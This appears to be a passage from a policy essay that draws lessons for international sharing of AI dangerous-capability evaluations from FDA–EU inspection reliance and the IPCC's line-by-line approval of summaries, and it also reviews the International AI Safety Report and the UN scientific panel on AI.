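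India and China have nearly 40% of the foreign factories that supply the United States, and neither has such an agreement with the FDA. The EU–US agreement lets each side use the other's inspections in third countries but doesn't require it.

The FDA began doing this in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of its travel. It used European reports on factories in countries such as India and China about 30 times in the 2021 financial year and fewer than five times in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less too. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that after a pilot, European authorities could accept FDA inspections outside the United States from 1 October 2025. They decide case by case, and a favourable FDA report lets them postpone their own inspection. One of the conditions in EMA (2025) is that the last FDA inspection must not have ended in "Official Action Indicated",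 the most serious of the FDA's three classes.

Each regulator must accept the other's inspections in the other's own territory, even though inspectors there might favour domestic companies. Acceptance is optional for inspections in India, where neither side has an industry of its own to protect. The rules probably differ because visiting inspectors often see less. The FDA, for example, historically announced foreign inspections in advance and let the factory supply the interpreter. Local inspectors may have a motive to be lenient, but they know the plant and have legal power over it.

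An AI institute from a country with no stake in the result may likewise be impartial and still test a model poorly if it has only a few days, no help from the developer and tools that don't suit the model.

### Savings and failures

The agreement has saved a fair amount of work. GAO found that in the 2019 financial year, the FDA used about 100 European reports on European factories in place of its own inspections. By 2023 the number was almost 200, equal to nearly a fifth of the 1,065 inspections the FDA did itself that year.

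The effect is also visible in Germany, where GAO counted 69 FDA inspections in 2019 and 20 in 2023, a fall of 71%. The FDA's total fell by 36% over the same period, mostly because of the pandemic and a shortage of staff. The German numbers are small and depend on what is counted (for 2022, the article on FDA visits to the EU gives 36 and GAO gives 14), but the agreement probably contributed to the steeper fall in Germany.

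Reliance on other regulators' inspections has sometimes failed for practical reasons. A foreign regulator once sent the FDA a three-page report with too little detail to use. When the FDA asks European authorities to inspect a plant on its behalf, they sometimes don't, and it has to do the work itself. Reports from countries without a mutual recognition agreement take FDA staff a lot of time to review, because they have to judge each one from scratch.

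Cutting trips to Europe also made the job harder for inspectors, because a larger share of their foreign travel was then to India and China. Travel was already the main reason inspectors left.

The FDA's difficulty keeping experienced inspectors is a serious matter for the regulators that depend on it. Between October 2021 and June 2024 it hired 105 inspectors into a general pool of about 230 posts and lost 105. By June 2024, 36% of the inspectors in that pool did not have enough experience to inspect a foreign factory alone. Four of the seven posts in its India office and seven of the nine in China were vacant. The EU nevertheless widened its reliance on FDA inspections outside the United States in October 2025, less than a year after GAO published these figures. Making this wider reliance voluntary was prudent, since a 2017 assessment of the FDA provides little information about an inspector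 hired in 2023.

An AI institute can change even faster, because a few departures could remove most of what it knows about one kind of test. For example, the White House planned to move three senior American officials in October 2026. An audit every five or six years would be much too infrequent.

### Whether inspectors are gentler at home

The best evidence on whether European inspectors overlook problems at domestic manufacturers is indirect. In 2016 the FDA inspected about 400 drug plants in the EU and gave its most serious classification after only 5% of the visits. In the 2019 financial year, the figure for all FDA inspections, at home and abroad, was 13%. If European inspectors had been overlooking problems, the FDA should have found more bad plants in the EU.

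The FDA doesn't look especially lenient toward American companies. Citeline's *Despite Globalization, Three Quarters of Serious Issues FDA Found Were in US* reports that American plants accounted for nearly three quarters of the serious problems the FDA found in the financial years 2009 to 2014, partly because the FDA inspected more of them. Inspections in Asia were somewhat more likely to find serious problems than inspections in the US, and inspections in Europe were much less likely to.

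These comparisons have a weakness, because the FDA usually gave foreign factories notice, and a plant with weeks to prepare can clean up. In 2022 the FDA started a pilot in India and China that should show how much this matters. It plans to compare the findings of about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections. By May 2024 it had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced, and expected to need several more years.

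Familiarity, like nationality, could make inspectors lenient. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported on researchers who wanted the FDA to rotate its inspectors because repeat visits by the same person can lead to complacency. An AI institute that tests the same developer's models every few months, with the developer's engineers helping, could have the same problem.

The cleanest test for home favouritism would be to have a domestic and a foreign inspector visit the same factory independently and compare their reports. This sometimes happened by accident before the agreement, when the FDA and European regulators inspected the same plant in the same year. The agreement is meant to stop such duplication, but the more duplicate inspections the regulators cut, the less they learn about whether their trust is still justified. It would be sensible to keep some for this reason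 alone. Measurement laboratories do something similar in their regular comparison exercises.

If two inspections of the same plant disagree, the FDA says that each is a "snapshot in time" and that the regulators should discuss why they differ. This is reasonable because conditions in a factory change from week to week, but the same explanation would fit almost any disagreement, including one caused by favouritism. AI testers have an advantage here because two institutes can test exactly the same version of a model and repeat the test as often as they like.

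### Same evidence, opposite decisions

Two good regulators can also agree on the facts and reach opposite decisions. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug from the American company Biogen. That December, the EMA's expert committee recommended refusing it. Both relied mainly on the same two large trials, whose results conflicted. The drug did clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA accepted this as reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which is enough for an accelerated approval under US law. The European committee thought the link between clearing amyloid and helping patients had not been established.

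The difference in legal standards is enough to explain the split, though a suspicious European could point out that Biogen is American. The FDA's outside advisers had voted in public that the evidence was too weak, so foreign regulators could see the dissent before making their own decisions.

The disagreement didn't stop either side from using the other's factory inspections. If the Europeans had been bound to recognise the FDA's decision on the drug, they would have had to accept a standard of proof they rejected. Regulators who rely only on each other's factual findings can cooperate without first agreeing on how much risk or uncertainty is acceptable.

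### WHO's list of trusted authorities

Many countries can't afford to audit foreign regulators. They used to rely on those that WHO called stringent regulatory authorities. Regulators got that label mostly by belonging to an international council, or being linked to one of its members, before 23 October 2015. The list was made up of rich countries' regulators, and it no longer changed, whatever happened to the agencies on it.

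WHO is replacing this with a list based on performance. An agency has to meet a set of benchmarks and then pass an evaluation of how it works in practice, after which an advisory group makes a recommendation. Britain, Canada and Japan joined in August 2025, bringing the total to 39 agencies (WHO, 2025). The WHO list of July 2025 specifies the types of product and the tasks, such as factory inspection or monitoring side effects, for which each agency qualifies, and has a column for the renewal date. Countries that use the list are still responsible for their own decisions.

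The Network of AI institutes is more like the old system. Its members are the governments that joined, and it has published common methods rather than judgements about which members can carry out which tests. Membership is therefore little help to a small country deciding whether to trust a member's results from testing AI hacking abilities.

In its guidance, WHO also advises regulators to rely on an original assessment where possible, because the decision they are reading may itself be based on someone else's. If five governments announced that an AI model was safe, but four had only read the fifth's report, the model would have been assessed only once.

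### What AI institutes could copy

The easiest practice to borrow from medicines regulators is accepting an institute's results in some areas but not others. A government could accept UK AISI's results on hacking but not on biology, or accept its results on Chinese open models while waiting for more evidence on American closed ones. This is better than asking whether an institute is trustworthy in general, which tends to turn into asking whether its government is a friend.

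Institutes could also watch each other work. An observer from Japan or Kenya could sit in on an American test with a checklist, read the logs and see how the draft became the published report. The observer wouldn't need to access the model's weights or write any tests, and could check far more work than by repeating it all.

WHO's insistence on "sameness" applies almost directly to AI evaluations. Before a regulator relies on a foreign assessment, it must verify that the product is essentially the same one, and the manufacturer should point out anything learned since the first application. AI developers could likewise tell the second government about any changes to a model or its safeguards since the first government's tests.

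### Where the comparison breaks down

Factory inspectors work from written standards on matters such as sterile rooms, record-keeping and training, and the FDA puts each inspected factory into one of three classes. Dangerous-capability tests have no agreed pass mark. An institute can share a model's hacking score, but no common rule determines whether that score makes the model too dangerous to release, so other governments have no verdict to recognise. For now, AI testing is therefore suited to reliance but not to recognition.

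Governments can also rely more easily on a foreign finding that a model has a dangerous capability than on a finding that it lacks one. If the logs show that a model broke into a simulated network, a foreign expert can read them and be convinced. If the model failed, the expert also needs to know how hard the testers tried to make it succeed, which is difficult to judge from a distance. A medicines inspection that finds no faults raises a similar doubt, but regulators have had decades to agree on what a thorough inspection includes.

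This process would also be too slow for some AI models. The medicines agreement allows 30 days just to send a report, which is fine for a factory that will be there for years, but Kimi K3's weights were due out within two weeks of its release.

The biggest difference between medicines regulators and AI institutes is bargaining power. The EU and the United States sell drugs to each other, so either can insist on inspecting a factory, and a company that refuses may lose its customers there. Britain has a skilled AI institute but few frontier models that Americans would want to test, so it had little to bargain with when the White House held back new American models in September 2026. A British medicines regulator that doubts an FDA report can ask to visit the factory, but UK AISI has no such right to retest a closed model.

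## How governments approve IPCC summaries, and what approval changes

A medicines regulator can accept a foreign inspector's facts and still make its own decision. The 195 governments in the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, have a harder job because they must agree on wording. For a Summary for Policymakers to pass by consensus, neither Saudi Arabia, which depends on oil exports, nor Saint Lucia, which is threatened by rising seas, can still object to any sentence in it. AI institutes would need a similar process if they wanted rival governments to sign one account of what a model can do.

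### From outline to final text

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. In rounds of up to seven years, scientists write three long reports on the physical climate, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it (mitigation), followed by a synthesis report that combines them. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* puts the scale of the work at 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments.

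Governments decide whether the IPCC will produce a report and approve its outline, which sets the chapter titles. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, describes delegates checking how different audiences might read each term in the outline. Some delegates have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage, years before the report had any findings.

The authors then write without governments in the room, and three rounds of review follow. Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, along with an early version of the summary. In the third round, governments send written comments on only the last draft of the summary. According to Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, the authors have roughly two weeks to revise it before the approval session, and delegates often receive the new text a day or even an hour before the session opens. The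 timing is partly tactical, because the scientists who chair the session know that an early release gives governments time to build stronger objections, while a late one may lead the session to start with complaints.

The session takes about a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order by country, facing a screen that shows the text with every change marked. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, and the authors responsible for it explain the evidence from the podium. Delegates ask for changes, and the authors say whether the full report supports them.

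If a few delegations are still unhappy, the chair may send them to a "huddle", an informal talk with the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. A larger disagreement goes to a contact group, a formal side meeting with two delegates as co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Whatever wording they agree on returns to the full session, which passes a sentence when nobody asks to speak.

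Governments approve only the summary of an IPCC report, and accept the full report as a whole. According to the IPCC's fact sheet on endorsement, approval means agreeing to the text line by line, while acceptance means confirming that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing its sentences. For a synthesis report, governments approve the short summary line by line and go through the longer text section by section.

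### What stops a government from rewriting the science

The main protection is the authors' presence. A delegate who wants a weaker sentence has to persuade the people who wrote it, in front of other governments, that the full report supports the change. De Pryck writes that the IPCC would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without the authors' consent. But authors are also under strong pressure to compromise. At the 2014 synthesis session, governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day.

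The long report is the second protection. It is public, so anyone can compare it with the summary and see what governments left out. But the authors may have to edit the long report after approval to make it consistent with the summary. The IPCC requires them to list these changes in writing, so readers can at least see when the approved summary has altered the scientific text.

Outside observers also attend, including the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, an independent reporting service whose accounts name the countries that ask for changes and those that oppose them. These accounts are the best public record of the sessions, but Hughes notes that they don't attribute remarks to countries in huddles and contact groups, where delegates do much of the hardest bargaining and pressure is probably greatest.

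### One objector, or several

A country that objects alone is in a weak position to block a summary, even though approval requires consensus. Under the IPCC's early rules, when governments couldn't agree, differing views had to be explained and, "upon request, recorded". The record may be a footnote in the summary, but De Pryck reports that delegates are reluctant to be named there and usually ask for their reservations to go into the session's minutes, which few people read.

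The 1995 session in Madrid on the physical science shows how this works. The Saudi delegation, led by Mohammad Al Sabban, repeatedly objected to text, skipped the side meeting in which other delegates were working out a compromise, and then objected to the compromise. When the lead author, Ben Santer, lost his temper, Al Sabban told him that his job was to serve the world's governments and not to have an independent opinion. But no other country took the Saudi side, and the Saudi delegation withdrew its objection when the summary would have carried a footnote naming Saudi Arabia alone.

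A group of objectors is much harder to deal with than a single objector. If several large countries refuse a passage, a footnote would show a split between blocs without embarrassing any one country, and the session is usually running late. Governments can then agree by consensus to delete the passage. No government dissents from the final text, so it has no footnote showing that a passage was removed.

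### Who has the staff to argue

Hughes counted the delegates at the sessions that approved five synthesis reports between 1990 and 2023. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate and only 31 sent more than two on average. A lone delegate can't follow two contact groups at once or stay alert through the all-night sessions at the end.

She also counted how often the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentioned each country in its accounts of the three main approval sessions of 2021 and 2022. About 30 countries did most of the talking. The European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

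In Hughes' account, how much a country speaks depends less on the size of its delegation than on how well its delegates know the procedure and the science, and on whether its government prepared a position. Japan has sent an average of 15 people to synthesis sessions and speaks far less than India, which has averaged fewer than three. Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the interventions. Some countries can't prepare a position. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied had not reviewed any of the reports in question, and Hughes thinks the true share is probably higher.

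The same rich countries supply most of the people who write the summaries. Across the last two rounds, 60% of the drafting authors came from 14 countries, and the United States, Germany and Britain provided about a third. A government with its own scientists on the drafting team has less need to fight in the plenary. Delegates from developing countries often see approval as their one chance to challenge a text that other countries' experts framed, which is a fair reason to want a say in approval.

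### How much the text changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft that governments reviewed with the final text for eight summaries from 2007 to 2014. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%, which suggests that the process involves more than governments cutting whatever they dislike.

For the 2014 summary on the effects of climate change, they went further and classified all 886 revisions by purpose, giving each one up to two purposes. Authors had made 598 of them before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during it. The two sets differ:

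| Purpose of the revision | Before the session (% of purposes) | During the session (% of purposes) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20 | 13 |
| Scientific rigour | 18 | 10 |
| Covering more examples and concepts | 8 | 15 |
| Relevance to policy | 6 | 15 |
| Emphasis and balance | 12 | 17 |

Most of this looks harmless or useful. A delegate who asks for an example from West Africa is probably improving the text for readers there. Political pressure would be easiest to hide under "emphasis and balance", since a government that wants a finding played down will naturally say the sentence is unbalanced.

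The researchers who classified the revisions were also insiders. One of the four, Chris Field, co-chaired the group that produced this summary. He called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, and he and his colleagues had an obvious interest in finding that approval works. But they published their list of revisions, so a sceptic can reclassify them.

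Passages known to be sensitive often got longer during approval. A 2013 passage on why warming had apparently slowed grew from 54 words to 128, and findings on global economic damage, which had leaked to the press, grew from 113 to 259. The extra words may explain a difficult point or obscure it with qualifications, and a word count can't show which. Hughes suspects the second in at least one case, the 2022 mitigation summary, which grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. She thinks some governments may have wanted a document that was harder to use.

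Two of the eight summaries lost much more text than the others. In the 2007 summary on effects, 47 words were deleted for every 100 added, and in the 2014 mitigation summary, 33 were. The other six lost between 7 and 17. Participants remember both approval sessions as unusually bitter. Mach and colleagues acknowledge that deletions on this scale may have distorted the content.

### Whether authors favour comments from home

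Governments can also exert pressure through the authors, before the approval session begins. They nominate candidates, but the IPCC's elected leadership, the Bureau, chooses among them. For the last round, it chose 721 of 2,858 nominees.

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied the 4,954 written comments that governments sent on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. Research assistants checked each comment and found that the IPCC authors had changed the text in response to 31% of them, and that 8% had led to a deletion. Crippa and Bayer then used the references in each paragraph to identify the chapter authors responsible for it, and calculated what share of them worked in the country that had sent the comment.

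The analysis compared comments on the same passage and allowed for each country's general rate of success, so that well-staffed governments wouldn't distort the result. A comment had an estimated 43% chance of changing the text if none of the university academics responsible for it worked in the commenting country, and a 63% chance if about a third of the author team did. The 43% figure is above the 31% average because it is the model's estimate for particular conditions, so the rise matters more than the level. The chance of a deletion rose from 4% to 8%, though the evidence for that is weaker.

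The effect was largest for university academics and much weaker for ministry staff and others outside research. Pressure from ministries should have affected government employees most, so Crippa and Bayer attribute the effect to career incentives instead. Governments hand out research money and appointments, and an academic gains if the home government's priorities appear in an IPCC summary.

The study can't quite rule out a more ordinary explanation. A country with a leading expert on methane may also have officials who write unusually good comments about methane, perhaps after talking to that expert. Adjusting for a country's overall success doesn't remove an advantage on only one topic. The researchers controlled for the length, readability and vocabulary of each comment, but those are poor measures of whether the comment was right.

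Their own experiment offers some support for this explanation. They asked IPCC authors to judge six invented comments, each randomly labelled as coming from the author's own country or another, so that a comment's quality couldn't vary with its origin. Among the 167 who took part, the home label made no clear difference and, if anything, lowered the chance of acceptance. The researchers attribute this to the artificial setting, in which each author decided alone and may have worried about looking biased. That is also possible, and the sample was much too small to detect a modest effect, so the question remains open.

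Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, found that governments concentrate their comments on passages that affect their own economies. These governments include oil producers and countries that eat a lot of beef, emit a lot of carbon through land use or are especially vulnerable to climate change. Bayer and Crippa don't assume bad faith, since a government may know things about its own farms that a global assessment has missed.

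### The missing income groups

The best-documented deletion happened in April 2014, when governments at the session on the mitigation summary removed graphs of greenhouse gas emissions that grouped countries by income. Countries were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement of 2015, and how to group them was among the most contentious questions. The Kyoto Protocol had set emission targets only for developed countries. Graphs by income would separate fast-growing middle-income economies from poor ones and show how quickly emissions in the middle-income group were rising.

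The split had already appeared in the written comments. One government complained that the draft left out the role of Asian coal in driving up global emissions. Another wanted to delete a phrase about the rapid growth of emissions in countries without Kyoto targets. The IPCC removed most of the countries' names from the collected 2014 comments, but its list for the 2022 report includes the names, which Crippa and Bayer's study depended on.

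A contact group met over three days without reaching agreement, and governments then removed the graphs and the accompanying text. Mach and colleagues count three lost figures and ten lost panels, while Hughes gives four figures. The summary no longer included any of the comparison or referred readers to the same material in the full report. The section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233 at the same time. Its author, the economist Robert Stavins, wrote afterwards that delegates in the small groups had worked to suppress text that might harm their negotiating positions.

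Authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, and Stavins posted his deleted section on his blog. The protections worked in the sense that anyone who wanted the material could find it. But Hughes considers the authors' protest largely symbolic, because negotiators use the approved summary, which no longer contained the comparison.

The outcome also depended on who was in the room and how the session went. A few weeks earlier, governments had approved a box in the summary on effects about what counts as dangerous climate change, which the UN climate treaty aims to avoid. The box had grown by a third. That autumn, governments deleted the synthesis report's box on the same part of the treaty.

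### Interlaken, March 2023

Governments approved the most recent synthesis in Interlaken, Switzerland, at a session that was due to end on Friday 17 March 2023 but finished on the Sunday. Such an overrun is hardest on a country with one delegate, who has been awake for most of two nights and may have a flight to catch. Some small states had outside help. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which was not on the list of participants at any earlier synthesis session that Hughes examined, registered four people, three of them from the research institute Climate Analytics.

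According to the approved summary, limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global emissions to fall by about 43% from their 2019 level by 2030 and by 60% by 2035. Both figures were included even though approval required consensus among governments, including those of the largest oil exporters. That December, at the UN climate talks in Dubai, almost 200 countries repeated both figures in their joint decision.

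Governments seem to approve alarming numbers about the world more easily than mildly embarrassing ones about themselves. A global total doesn't specify what any particular country must do, so each government can accept it and argue later about who should make the cuts. The 2014 graphs, by contrast, sorted countries into groups and showed whose emissions were growing.

### Left out, blurred or false

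Government influence could damage a summary by removing findings, making them vaguer or making them false. The evidence for removal is very good because the drafts are available and researchers have counted what was removed.

The evidence that approval makes summaries vaguer is also fairly good, though it comes more from observers than from measurement. During approval of the 2022 mitigation summary, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded Saudi Arabia asking seven times for the word "unabated" in sentences about cutting emissions. Unabated emissions are those that no technology captures. A call to cut unabated emissions may be sound, but it covers less than a call to cut all emissions.

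Changes to the stated level of confidence come closest to falsifying a result. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, for instance by dropping "very". Dropping it would have lowered the stated probability on the IPCC's scale from at least 90% to at least 66%. The summary kept "very likely". At the session on the effects of climate change that spring, an author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections lowered the certainty of a statement, although accounts differ. If the authors believed the original level was right and accepted the lower one only to finish the session, the published statement misrepresented their judgement.

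None of these researchers documents a final summary that states something the full report contradicts. They didn't look for one systematically, which makes this less reassuring, but hostile governments and angry authors have both had good reason to publicise such a case. The authors' right to point to the full report seems much better at keeping false statements out of the summary than at preventing true ones from being removed. According to an article in Resources, the full reports largely succeed in summarising the research accurately and objectively.

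Omissions can still mislead people. The 2022 mitigation report barely mentions phasing out fossil fuels, after producer countries lobbied against such language. At the climate talks in Dubai, critics attacked the Emirati presidency for claiming that there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out, and a spokesperson replied that the presidency was simply quoting the science. The presidency could use as evidence a gap in the report that governments had helped to create.

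### Do governments stand by what they approved?

Defenders of approval usually accept that some content is lost, but argue that governments come to own the findings in return. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told heads of government in 2009 that they had all approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A delegate who has spent a week arguing over a sentence can hardly dismiss it as foreign propaganda in treaty negotiations. De Pryck confirms that participants generally expect this effect, and the Dubai decision is a good example of it.

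Critics think the summaries lose too much in approval. After the 2014 deletions, some authors complained that the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. Several researchers have suggested giving more prominence to the technical summaries, which scientists write and governments don't approve line by line.

Approval also gives governments less ownership of a summary than the theory suggests, and that ownership may not extend beyond the delegation. The 2025 study of British parliamentarians found that they underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak, although their government had approved the summary containing the answer. A government can even disown a text it has just approved. In 2018 the United States joined the consensus on the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C but stated in the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings.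 Two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let the UN climate talks "welcome" the report.

The United States has since gone further, missing the IPCC session in Hangzhou in February and March 2025, its first absence in the panel's history, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. In January 2026 President Trump ordered US withdrawal from the IPCC, the UN climate treaty and dozens of other international bodies.

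This weakens the strong version of the ownership argument. American delegates had approved summaries line by line for more than three decades, under presidents of both parties, and a later president still withdrew. Approval binds the officials who took part, and perhaps the government they served, but it can't bind a successor who thinks the process is hostile.

Approval doesn't stop a government from rejecting the findings, but it makes it awkward to ignore them quietly, as most governments with an inconvenient report would prefer to do. To reject the findings, the United States had to publish a disclaimer and eventually leave the IPCC, both in full public view. The remaining governments are as bound as they ever were.

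But the bargain now looks worse. The governments most likely to disown a finding are often the ones that demand the biggest concessions while it is being written. If they may leave anyway, the other governments have accepted a weaker text for little in return. The American departure might make the next summaries easier to agree on, but Saudi Arabia and other objectors remain, and they may now find it harder to leave the objections to others.

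### What approval would do to a test score

Suppose the ten governments in the Network of AI institutes had to approve, line by line, a finding that an American model had broken into a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts. The IPCC's record suggests that the number itself would probably not change. The testers would attend with their logs, as IPCC authors attend with the full report, so a delegate who wanted to change "six" to "four" would have no evidence to cite.

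Governments would be much more likely to change the sentence around the number. A score for one member's product is closer to the 2014 graphs than to a global emissions total, because it identifies who has the problem. The American delegation might ask to remove the company's name, arguing that the purpose was to study risk, not to rank firms. Others would want a reminder that the simulated network had no defenders, and a balancing line about the model's usefulness to people who protect networks. After two days the text might read: "Some advanced models can complete simulated attacks under laboratory conditions, which differ from real networks." That would be true, but a bank would learn almost nothing from it about how urgently to patch its systems.

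The Network's members have already withheld the names of models from joint exercises, even without an approval rule. If there were one, the country whose company made the model could hold out until the others agreed to drop the finding. Objectors in the IPCC usually need allies, but this country wouldn't if the other members depended on its goodwill for access to the next model. Saudi Arabia had no comparable leverage over the delegations that isolated it in Madrid.

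Staffing would also be a problem, because few of the ten governments have people who can interpret the private logs behind a hacking score. In the IPCC, the evidence is published research that any well-prepared delegation can look up. A round of written comments followed by a week of negotiation would also be too slow for a model like Kimi K3.

Excluding governments from approving a text doesn't by itself protect its numbers from political pressure. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranked countries each year by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments did not approve it line by line. Bayer and Crippa cite evidence of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, which followed pressure from some governments, including China's, to adjust their rankings. The bank abandoned the series in 2021. Governments had a strong interest in their own rankings, and some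 pressed the staff who compiled them, out of sight of other members. In an IPCC session, a delegate who wants a change at least has to ask for it in front of other governments.

AI institutes would do better to borrow parts of the IPCC's procedure than all of it. Governments could approve the outline, meaning the list of abilities to test and the format of the results table, before anyone runs the model and learns whom the results will embarrass. Later, governments could send written comments, as they already do on some AI science reports that don't need approval, and the institutes could publish each comment with the country's name and the testers' reply.

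The IPCC's use of footnotes to record dissent is also worth adopting. If the United States disputed the figure of six attempts out of ten, the report could print it with a note that the American government disagreed, and why. This would work only if members gave up the option to delete a finding by consensus, since governments in the IPCC avoid footnotes by deleting findings. Readers in Nairobi or Beijing would then see both the score and the objection, and it would be useful for them to know that the objection came from the model's home country.

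## AI science reports that governments comment on but do not approve

Two groups of scientists already write international reports on AI that no government has to approve. The older group writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The other is a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations set up in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Like the IPCC, both groups summarise other people's research and run no tests of their own.

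### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's team published an interim version of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, with each participating country nominating one member. Australia nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

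More than 30 people write the report and show early drafts to outside specialists. The national nominees, senior scientific advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry then read a consolidated draft. The nominees give "technical feedback only", which the writers use where they think it appropriate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writers had full discretion over the content of the 2026 edition and that Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility. Saudi Arabia's nominee can ask for a softer sentence but, unlike a Saudi delegate to the IPCC, can't hold up the report until the writers agree.

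Companies have much the same rights as governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the 2026 draft, which discusses their own models. None of the 18 companies listed as reviewers is Chinese, although China's government had a nominee.

Britain has closer ties to the report than any other country. The secretariat consists of nine staff from UK AISI and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Nothing suggests that the secretariat has steered a finding, but a sceptical government would want to know what the secretariat does with reviewers' comments before they reach the writers.

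Under the report's rules, as summarised on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, the writers should work towards consensus and explain where and why experts differ, and they may note dissenting views. The 2026 chapters on hacking and on biological weapons present disagreement as a split between unnamed groups of experts. Some think the difficulty of getting equipment and materials would still stop most novices from making a biological weapon, while others think AI has made the job somewhat easier. This is a good way to present a scientific dispute, and the references show who holds each view. But they don't show whether any writer or national nominee objected to the wording, so they are not much help to a reader looking for political disputes.

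### Which governments took part

Twenty-nine countries nominated someone for the 2026 edition, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The countries include China, India, France, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States or Russia.

The United States probably took part in the first edition and left the panel during work on the second. The panel drew on the countries invited to Bletchley, which included the United States, and the British government still counted 30 countries on the panel in July 2025. Neither document names the missing country or gives a reason for its absence.

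Nominating an expert is also a weak form of backing. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Britain and India went a little further by each having a minister write a foreword.

The report does not seem to have lost much content by having no American nominee, because the writers didn't need American consent to discuss American companies. But the lack of a nominee gives Washington an easy reason to ignore the report.

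### Models named, countries mostly not

Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in hacking. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws organisers had planted in real software. They also concluded that AI couldn't yet carry out a long attack reliably without human help.

On biological weapons, the reports say that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. They also describe an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. In that study, models without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks that stood in for the steps of acquiring a weapon, whereas earlier studies had found small effects or none.

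The writers name companies and models freely. For example, they explain that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released particular models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. The Network has not been this specific in its joint exercises on agents.

They are vaguer about attackers. The hacking chapter mentions groups linked to "nation-states" but doesn't name the states. It also describes an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work, without naming the attacker or the developer that reported it. No government had the power to require these omissions, so it seems that authors can leave out names even when government delegates don't approve the text.

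Even without an approval session, a yearly report is too slow to keep up with AI hacking capabilities, though it is much faster than the IPCC's reports. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview had completed one of UK AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end, so the report's conclusion about long attacks was out of date within months.

### How the UN chose its panel

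The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution that passed by consensus, sets the UN panel's mandate. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. It may cover only non-military uses of AI, which excludes some of what governments most want to know. Its members treat military uses of chemical and biological technology as outside their remit, and it isn't clear whether hacking by an intelligence agency would be within it.

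Anyone could apply for a seat on the UN's scientific panel on AI, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The UN Secretary-General picked 40 of them, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and submitted the list to the General Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and nobody who works for the UN can join. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

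Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. An early draft from the UN (2025) only encouraged disclosure. The final rule is still incomplete, because the resolution doesn't require the disclosures to be published and doesn't say when a member should step aside.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague text that left open how it would get its rules of procedure. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from the technology industry, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) writes in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's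 Ties* that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September 2026, after Byline Times reported on the panel's links to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The vote on its members

The General Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. According to the UN's account of the meeting, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

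The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer, a Philippine news outlet, quotes another American objection, that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel nevertheless has two American and two Chinese members.

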